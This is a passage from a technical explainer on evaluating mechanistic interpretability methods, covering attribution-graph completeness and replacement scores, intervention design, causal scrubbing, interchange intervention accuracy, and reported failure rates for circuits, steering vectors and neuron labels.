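Both scores start from the same matrix. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

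adds up the strengths of all paths between any two nodes. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by those tokens' probabilities.

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output goes all the way back to the prompt:

replacement = influence of prompt tokens ÷ (influence of prompt tokens + influence of error nodes)

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs:

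completeness = Σ vₜ(1 − εₜ) ÷ Σ vₜ

The sum covers all nodes that have inputs. εₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and vₜ is the node's influence, or its probability if it is an output token.

Suppose a prompt token activates feature 1, which activates feature 2, which produces the output, and that feature 1, feature 2 and the output each get 20% of their input from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input is explained. The prompt token's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the replacement score is 0.51. With more steps that each had the same share of error, the replacement score would fall towards zero while completeness stayed at 0.8.

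This helps explain the scores that Ameisen and colleagues report for one prompt on an 18-layer research model. The CLT's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Keeping 80% of the input at each of 2.3 steps leaves about 60%, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps leaves about 40%, which are both close to the reported replacement scores. This calculation combines two prompts, so it is only suggestive, but shorter paths could account for most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score.

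Scores reported since then vary with the model, the dictionary and what counts as explained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Neuronpedia's stricter versions of the scores, which credit only features that the researcher has placed in a group. The values for its two graphs about capital cities come from a forum post on the same project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

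| Source | Model or task | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT | 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders | Same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders with a linear connection | GPT-2 | – | 0.72 |
| *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* | Two graphs, grouped features only | 0.83 | 0.53 |

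These rows are not a ranking, because small models have fewer layers in which errors can build up and researchers treat unusual tokens differently. For instance, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues added an extra token to the start of each GPT-2 prompt and excluded it from the graph, because GPT-2's activation at the first token is unusually large.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. Zhuo and colleagues compared their flexible CLT with one that used the same number of features in every layer. The flexible CLT had higher replacement and completeness scores, although its average FVU was only slightly lower (27.1% against 27.6%).

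However, lower reconstruction error does not always produce a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues added a linear connection to their per-layer transcoders. This reduced the error but did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2. The connection also passes along errors from earlier layers, which do not count toward the replacement score.

They also fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the model behave more normally with all of them inserted. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Transcoders can apparently bring the output closer to the original model's while their features account for less of the influence in the graph. Anyone choosing between dictionaries should therefore report both measures.

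Pruning lowers the scores predictably if the contribution of each removed node is added to the error node at the same layer and token. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. A published graph with a few dozen nodes may therefore leave much more unexplained than the unpruned score suggests. For a small final graph, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend training a dictionary with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the graph should keep, then pruning the rest.

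A graph can also score well despite a serious gap, because influence that passes through frozen attention counts as explained. A graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, loses no points for failing to show how the model found "Sally". The score uses absolute values, so errors count against it even when they cancel. If a node receives +5 from a feature, +3 from one error node and −3 from another, the errors have no net effect on the node but make up 6/11 of its input in the score.

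The scores also don't measure whether anyone can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the replacement score to graphs built from the model's own neurons and points out that using all the neurons gives a perfect score of 1.0. Such a graph has no reconstruction error, but it is as hard to read as the model. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features.

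Larger units can make a graph easier to read by discarding detail before scoring. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation, so that a long exchange needs far fewer nodes. The SAE's normalised squared error was 0.097 on these averages. On individual tokens it was 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A graph of turn averages may help trace the tone or topic of a reply, but a high score is weak evidence that the graph captures how the model chose a particular word.

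### Half of the outputs and a quarter of the prompts

Ameisen and colleagues report that when their CLT replaces a model's MLPs, the output still matches the original model's in about 50% of cases. This replacement model has no error nodes or frozen attention, so errors can build up from layer to layer and change where the model attends. The 50% figure comes from an 18-layer research model and its largest CLT, which had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features, so the 50% figure should not be applied to Haiku.

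A match means both models ranked the same next token first. The researchers tested this on a random sample of tokens from public text, but kept only those the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, so the two models might agree more often on ordinary text. The sample also leaves out the original model's wrong predictions, so the test doesn't measure whether the replacement model would repeat them.

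The test can understate how much of the computation the features capture, because a single bad reconstruction can change the top token even if the features captured nearly everything else. It can also overstate it, because a match counts fully even when the other probabilities are wrong or the transcoder produced the right token through a different computation from the model's. The 50% is therefore not the share of the computation that the features explain. Researchers can still study prompts that fail the test, because error nodes let them draw a graph for any prompt.

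The other widely quoted figure comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper reports that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and says that this is difficult to quantify precisely.

This quarter is the share of prompts for which the researchers judged the results satisfying. They also chose the prompts, so the success rate on a random sample could be quite different. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure does not show how many of the remaining prompts failed because the graph was full of error nodes, because attention performed the important computation, or because the result was too complicated to follow. It also does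 not measure how often interventions fail, because many unsatisfying graphs would not have produced a hypothesis to test.

The replication report supports the general picture but gives no rate. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, including a graph of Gemma 2 2B in which Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin. But they say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. By the time of the report, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Judging a random sample of these by a criterion fixed in advance would give a firmer estimate than the figure of a quarter.

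Even a careful count would leave some failures ambiguous. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line, with features for candidate words active at the preceding line break. They found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the CLT may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned at all. The feature would be missing from the graph in either case, so its absence doesn't show which happened.

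## Setting up an intervention that can prove a hypothesis wrong

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, and an intervention tests it only if some possible results would count against it. Before running the intervention, researchers should therefore decide what they predict, where and how to intervene, which controls to use, and how to score the result, in that order.

### Writing down the prediction

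The hypothesis that the "Digital" features matter for the acronym DAG rules out almost nothing, because most large changes to a model's activations affect its answer. A more testable hypothesis specifies the steps, for example that the "Digital" features activate features for saying D, which then activate the "say DAG" features. The researcher can then predict that suppressing the "Digital" features will weaken the "say DAG" features, by how much (at least half, for example), and what else should change or stay the same.

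The best way to separate rival hypotheses is often to predict what an intervention will leave unchanged. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph drawn by Ameisen and colleagues has one path to "basketball" from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". If the paths are parallel, suppressing either the Michael Jordan features or the "sport" features should make "basketball" less likely but have little effect on the other group. The experiments matched these predictions. If the two groups had formed a single chain, suppressing the earlier one would have weakened the later one too.

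A researcher can calculate some side effects in advance. Adding s times a unit direction v to an activation also changes its component along any other unit direction d by s(v·d). If the overlap v·d is 0.1 and s is 50, the component changes by 5, which could be large for a feature that is normally weak. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call such changes collateral damage. They point out that ordinary steering implicitly treats all non-target directions alike, and they propose choosing the new activation to minimise the expected squared change along other features, weighted by statistics of real activations. Researchers who use ordinary steering can still use the overlaps to decide which other features to monitor.

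### Choosing the component, layers and tokens

An intervention should change the component that the hypothesis names. A single feature often carries only part of a step, so Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of similar features at once. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it tests a claim about the group rather than about each feature in it. The nodes in a graph are features at particular tokens, so the intervention should change them only at those tokens. Suppressing a feature throughout the prompt tests a broader claim.

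Choosing layers is harder with a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 unit to layer 3, and in the real model the layer-3 unit appears only because of the layer-2 unit. Removing the layer-2 unit then removes both. If the researcher also subtracts 1 unit in layer 3, they remove the feature's effect there twice, leaving that layer at −1.

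Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher picks a range of layers, takes each MLP output yˡ in that range from a normal run, and changes it by the feature's own contribution:

new yˡ = yˡ + (M − 1) · a · dˡ

Here a is the feature's strength, dˡ is the direction it writes into layer l, and M is the steering factor. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it. The outputs in the range stay fixed at these values, and the model computes normally only after the range ends.

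Later MLPs in the range can't respond to the change, so any knock-on effects inside the range are lost. If the range covered every layer, the experiment would not test how the model's MLPs respond. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range so that they can respond. However, it uses the transcoder to calculate the response, and errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Constrained patching is therefore the better test of a graph.

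A hypothesis can also predict how the effect changes with the range of layers. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of reversing them should therefore level off before the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range covers the layers that would have passed the effect on. But in most of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes the measured effect look larger than it would with an end layer fixed in advance. A researcher can reduce this bias by choosing the end layer on one set of prompts and testing on another, or by choosing the controls' end layer in the same way.

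Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention during the intervention to stay consistent with the graph, so the experiment can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends. To see how the model would really behave, a researcher would need to repeat the run with attention unfrozen.

Freezing attention also makes part of the test almost certain to pass. Suppose the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C making a word more likely. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B is linear and set by fixed weights, so suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B. If the range ends at the layer where B gets its input, the reduction is guaranteed. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, only the effects on C and on the output are a real test. Counting B's fall as a success therefore inflates the success rate.

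### Choosing the change

| Change | What it tests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Whether the output depends on the component contributing anything | The component may never normally be zero |
| Mean ablation | Whether the output depends on how the component varies between inputs | The average may also be a value that never occurs |
| Resample ablation | Whether the output depends on what the component carries about this input | Results vary with the sample, so it takes many runs |
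| Patching from a chosen prompt | Whether a particular difference between two prompts passes through the component | The prompts may differ in unintended ways |
| Steering | Whether strengthening, weakening or reversing a direction has the predicted effect | Strong steering can change the answer whatever the direction represents |

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well with any numbers there. Resampling directly tests whether the component carries such information, because the inserted value is normal for that component but unrelated to the current input.

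Suppose an attention head outputs +10 on half of all inputs and −10 on the other half. Zero and mean ablation both set its output to 0, a value it never produces, and later layers may react to that. Resampling always inserts +10 or −10. The objection to zero ablation is weaker for dictionary features, since most of them are at zero on most tokens.

In most of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set features to the negative of their original value. They often found that setting features to zero did not meaningfully change the output, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the attribution graph is right. Constrained patching changes what a feature writes only up to the last layer of the chosen range, so its contributions to later layers remain. Similar features outside the chosen group, or the reconstruction error, may also carry the same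 information.

Suppose a signal has a strength of 10 and the chosen features supply 6 of it within the patched layers. Removing them leaves 4, which may be enough for the model to give its usual answer. Reversing them, by multiplying them by −1, leaves −2. But if the features supply 9 of the 10, reversing them leaves −8, a state the model may never enter on ordinary text. Reversal therefore corrects for the signal the features don't supply, but with unknown accuracy, and a result that appears only with reversal is weaker evidence than one that also appears with removal.

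The factor also needs to vary between groups. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the output, partly because the group contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six. The expected effect appeared at a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc. Raising the factor until the expected effect appears makes a negative result almost impossible. It is better to set a maximum in advance and report the effect at every factor tried, including for the controls.

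### Choosing controls

Changing the activation in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing it at all. The random change should have the same norm as the change being tested, because a larger change may have a larger effect simply due to its size. As with reconstruction errors, the difference between two unrelated real activations, rescaled to that norm, is a fairer control than a uniformly random direction.

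An unrelated feature that is active on the same token is an even stricter control, because the model uses that direction. If suppressing this unrelated feature changes the answer just as much, the first result is weak evidence about what the tested feature means. Redwood Research cites Nanda and Lieberum's study of a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In their account, the network uses a few key frequencies. Setting those to zero greatly increased the loss, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect.

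Comparing an explanation with simpler methods tests whether the explanation adds anything. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the damage to the output. A feature's influence along all paths in the graph predicted the damage better than its direct edge to the output, which predicted it better than the feature's strength. If strength alone had predicted the damage just as well, the graph would have added nothing to that prediction. For steering, the simpler method could be steering with the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts, which requires no dictionary.

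### Scoring 36 + 59

Whether an experiment counts as a success can depend on the scoring rule. In the addition experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one reversal changed the answer from 95 to 98, and the other changed it from 95 to 91. The doubling theory, in which the model adds the remaining digit to itself, predicts 98 and 92. The second result therefore counts as a success only if the rule allows an error of one.

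| Criterion | "Ends in 6" reversed: 98 | "Ends in 9" reversed: 91 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is no longer 95 | Match | Match |
| The last digit changes and the tens digit does not | Match | Match |
| The answer is within 1 of the doubling prediction | Match | Match |
| The answer equals the doubling prediction | Match | Mismatch |
| Measured change against predicted change | +3 against +3 | −4 against −3 |

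The graph itself supports only the weaker predictions that suppressing either final digit should weaken the last-digit pathway and leave the pathway for the sum's rough size mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues found this in the internal features as well as in the answers. When they instead suppressed the features for "about 30" and "about 59", the size pathway weakened but the last-digit pathway did not. When they reversed the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5, as expected if it still had the sum's rough size but had lost the last digit.

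The doubling theory adds features for "9 + 9" that must take over, which the graph for 36 + 59 omits because they are inactive there. One exact match in two predictions is also not strong evidence. If the last digit changed at random to one of the other nine, each prediction would have a 1 in 9 chance of being right, and the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (8/9)² ≈ 21%.

The two experiments therefore support separate pathways but give little support to doubling. A researcher who had predicted only that the answer would change would report two successes out of two, while one who had predicted the specific answers 98 and 92 would report one out of two. Both reports would be accurate, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success.

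One prompt is also a small sample. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns scoring into formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has no unnecessary parts. It applies these tests to six published circuits.

### Interchange interventions

Patching would give a sharper test of the last-digit pathway than reversal. The researcher could replace the "ends in 6" features with the last-digit features from 39 + 59. If last-digit features carry the last digit of the first number, the answer should be 98. This prediction does not depend on how the model responds to a reversed feature.

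Such a swap is an interchange intervention. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. They then run the network on a base input, replace one matched part with its value from a source input, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two give the same output:

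IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[N(b, z ← z(s)) = H(b, Y ← Y(s))]

N is the network, H is the algorithm, b and s are the base and source inputs, and z is the part of the network matched to variable Y. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of shapes. The task is to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes Y₁, whether the first pair matches, and Y₂, whether the second does, and then compares them. In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. Copying Y₂ from the source into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If the chosen neurons carry Y₂, copying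 their values in the same way should change the network's answer too.

IIA depends heavily on which input pairs the researcher tries. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. If the shapes are drawn at random from three kinds, two shapes match one time in three, so base and source have the same Y₂ with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. On those swaps the algorithm's answer does not change. A researcher who picked neurons with no effect in a network that solves the task would therefore still get an IIA of 56%. It is better to report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer.

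A low score does not rule out the algorithm, because the researcher may have matched its variables to the wrong parts of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* discusses this limitation. Since networks often spread a variable over many neurons, Geiger and colleagues describe a method that searches for a rotation of the activation in which the variable has its own coordinates.

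But a search over very flexible translations can find a match with almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, some translation perfectly matches any given network to any given algorithm. With non-linear translations, its experiments reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights. Restricting the search to linear translations avoids the problem but misses anything the network stores non-linearly. With either kind of translation, running the same search on a randomised copy of the network is an essential control.

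### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change one or two variables to test whether the model gives the new answer that the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing instead makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits, all at once, and if the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research illustrates causal scrubbing with a model that takes a list of numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, a later part D checks whether either is true, and the third number is irrelevant. For the input 5, 6, 7, the algorithm may replace A's activation with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It may replace anything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with a value from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and chooses new inputs at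 each step, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

The usual score compares average losses:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. One hypothesis about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance specified which heads matter. Two further accounts each described what some of those heads depend on. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with one account added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and has more chances to fail.

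The standard account of induction, the mechanism by which simple models complete "Aunt" with "Sally" after seeing the pair earlier, did worse on the test. In a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% with several changes to the hypothesis, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Because the researchers made these changes in response to the score, testing the revised hypothesis on new text would give a fairer final figure.

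Causal scrubbing can still accept a false hypothesis, because gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. Imagine a model that estimates a quantity perfectly unless the prompt contains a certain word, in which case its estimate is 2 too high. The word appears in half of the prompts, so the average error is 1. Now take the false hypothesis that the word has no effect. Scrubbing replaces the word's contribution with that from a random prompt:

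- In a quarter of runs the error falls from 2 to 0.
- In another quarter it rises from 0 to 2.
- In the remaining half it does not change.

The average error is still 1 and the hypothesis recovers 100%, although half of the individual estimates changed. Comparing the outputs on each input, instead of the average losses, would expose the mistake. But the hypothesis would then have to account for every random error the model makes, even if the researcher only wants to explain why it performs well on average.

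Redwood Research describes two ways a flawed hypothesis can appear to explain more of a model's performance than it does. First, a model may have one circuit that applies a rule of thumb and another that restrains it. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only lowers performance, so a hypothesis that ignores it can look better than it should. Second, replacing two correlated terms independently can reduce noise. If two identical error terms each have variance 1, their sum has variance 4, but after independent replacement it has variance 2. Testing the false claim that the terms are unrelated therefore improves the model's performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most.

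Causal scrubbing also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It allows a swap only when a property matches exactly, which suits categories better than continuous quantities. In the discussion below the post, a co-author attributes the method's limited adoption partly to the work it takes to implement and partly to how bad it makes explanations look. Another commenter reports that explanations of small modular-arithmetic models held up quite well.

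### Axioms for a whole interpretation

IIA and causal scrubbing both judge a hypothesis by the model's final output, so neither directly checks that the intermediate steps agree. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that include such a check. They divide the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps. Let aᵢ be the network's activation after step i, hᵢ the interpretation's i-th step, and sᵢ the interpretation's state when it has run on its own from the start. A function αᵢ translates activations into readable states, such as "the last digit is 5", and γᵢ translates states back into activations. The axioms are:

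1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ.
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)).
3. Prefix replaceability: replacing aᵢ with γᵢ(sᵢ) leaves the network's output unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: replacing aᵢ with γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁))) leaves the network's output unchanged.

Each axiom must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs. Under the component axioms, each step of the interpretation starts from a correct starting point taken from the network. Under the prefix axioms, mistakes can accumulate, so ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on up to 10%. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known 2023 study of modular addition offered evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

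To estimate ε, a researcher counts violations on test inputs and calculates a confidence interval, because a small sample can make ε look smaller than it is. For example, with no violations in 100 inputs, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval (the kind Palumbo and colleagues use) still reaches 3.6%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a modular addition model and to a two-layer transformer that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Applying them to language models is much harder because the axioms require readable, discrete states at every step, which an attribution graph with error nodes does not provide. The translation αᵢ also needs limits, for the same reason as in interchange interventions. If it is powerful enough to work out the last digit of a sum from the two original numbers, it can output the right state even if the network never computed it.

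## How often interventions fail to match the hypothesis

Published failure rates for interventions on language models range from 0% to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers changed inside the model and what they counted as a success. Nobody appears to have combined the rates across studies into an overall figure.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is the closest thing to a pooled survey. It audits interpretability papers by comparing the strength of their claims with the evidence behind them. A typical gap would occur when a paper shows that researchers can read a property from an activation, then concludes that the model uses the property. The audit found a gap in 99 claims, or 53.5%, which implies a total of about 185. The rate falls to 47.0% if 12 doubtful cases, where the gap rested only on a definite article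 or a conventional verb, are not counted as gaps. Neither figure measures how often interventions fail, because a claim can go beyond its evidence even when every intervention behind it worked.

### The same circuits under strict and loose tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, shows the effect of the criterion most clearly because it puts the same circuits through several tests. These circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs instead of learned features. To run a circuit alone, the team replaced the values on every connection outside it with values from an altered prompt. In one task, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number of at least 73. The altered prompt differs only in having 1901 in place of 1973, which removes that constraint.

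The team tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers. One handles the task about years, and another completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other two come from toy models, one for induction and one for predicting variable names in Python documentation. The team also tested two circuits that engineers had built into a model by hand, so the right answer is known.

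Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every connection should matter more than one from a random path that the team added to the circuit on purpose.

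Two looser tests check only whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The random circuit is drawn from the connections outside the circuit being tested in one version, and from the whole model in the other.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Against outside connections | Against the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
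| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The discovered circuits failed nine of the 12 strict tests, one of the four tests against the whole model, and none of the four tests against outside connections. The two hand-built circuits passed all of the strict tests, so it is possible to pass them.

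Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues assume that a circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a bad circuit can pass when there are too few inputs to expose it. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

Some failures are also more serious than others. The team could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, without making either much less faithful. Both circuits fail minimality because they contain unnecessary connections, which is a fairly harmless mistake. Failing independence is worse, because it means the model has task-relevant information outside the circuit.

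The results of even the looser tests depend on the replacement values. When those values came from altered prompts, removing the whole model did less damage on these same two tasks than removing the circuit alone, but this did not happen when the team used zeros. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a faithfulness metric based on interventions gives a better score to a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Its counts also vary greatly with the ablation method on some tasks.

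### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The hypothesis behind a steering vector is that a direction in activation space represents a behaviour. If so, adding the vector should make the behaviour more likely on every relevant prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested this on 40 datasets of two-option questions with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

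In each question, one option shows the behaviour and the other does not. The vector v is the average difference between the model's activations at the two options:

v = average of [a(question, option with the behaviour) − a(question, option without it)]

The team then added λv to the activation at the last token of new questions, for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. For each value, they measured how strongly the model favoured the option with the behaviour, as a difference in logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities). They fitted a line to the seven results for each question and called its slope the "steerability". A negative slope means that adding the vector tended to shift the model away from the behaviour instead of towards it.

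For every behaviour, some questions had a negative slope. In several datasets almost half of the questions did, so the effect on any one question was almost as likely to be negative as positive. An average can hide this. If the slope were +2 on 55% of questions and −1 on the other 45%, the average would be 0.65, and reporting only that average would make the vector look successful.

Some failures suggest that the vector represents something other than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the intended answer was A or B so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. But steering still often worked much better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. On yes-or-no questions, steering generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes". In many datasets, though, much of the variation remained unexplained.

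The failure rate also depends heavily on which behaviours a researcher picks. The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Testing only the easy datasets would have given a much lower failure rate with the same method. Adding instructions to the prompt weakened steering somewhat on average, but vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked.

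*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether many steering methods are unreliable because the kind of change they make does not fit how the model represents the target behaviour.

### Steering with labelled features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test that bears directly on learned dictionaries. It sampled 500 labels of Gemma Scope features at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. If a feature's label is "Golden Gate Bridge", adding the feature's direction should make the model mention the bridge.

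For each label, the team gave the model ten ordinary instructions and steered its responses at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

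score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a response that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets a 0.

| Method | Average score, out of 2 | Implied share of responses that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 11–55% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | 39–69% |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 76–88% |
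| SAE feature | 0.165 | 84–92% |

The last column is calculated from the average scores that Wu and colleagues report. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, when all three ratings are 1, and the highest is 2. If a share p of responses scored above 0, the average must lie between p and 2p, so an average of 0.165 means p is between 8% and 16.5%. This assumes that the team calculated the harmonic mean for each response before averaging.

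Even the best method in the table may have scored 0 on a large share of responses, so some of the SAE failures reflect the difficulty of the test. It is also impossible to tell from a score of 0 which rating caused it. For every steering method, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction. Researchers at Anthropic had found a similar drawback in 2024, when they tried to reduce social biases by steering features.

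The SAEs were at some disadvantage. For the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the version before instruction tuning. The labels came from an automatic pipeline that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas, which they blame for at least part of the result. They also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled examples. This raised the chance that a passage with the concept scored higher than one without it from about 70% to 92%, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore still be a poor way to produce it.

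In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised pipeline, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's reference score. If that reference score was near the benchmark's original 0.615, roughly 40–70% of responses would have scored 0, which is still high but well below the benchmark's 84%. The 84% rate therefore describes features with automatic labels and should not be applied to every feature an SAE learns. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work that tested ways to stop models from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code, in which SAEs offered one of the best available trade-offs between control and lost ability.

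### Neuron labels that pick the wrong neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways in which a label can be wrong. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score how well each label predicted the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

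They first checked the labels without changing anything in the model. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases the neurons fired on. GPT-4's own scores did not predict which of these top labels were better.

They then ran interchange interventions. In one example, the base prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, copying its values from the source should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They tested several common concepts this way, including numbers, verbs and places, with two tasks for each.

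For each task, they ranked the neurons in part of the model by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons chosen by measuring which ones fire on words for the concept.

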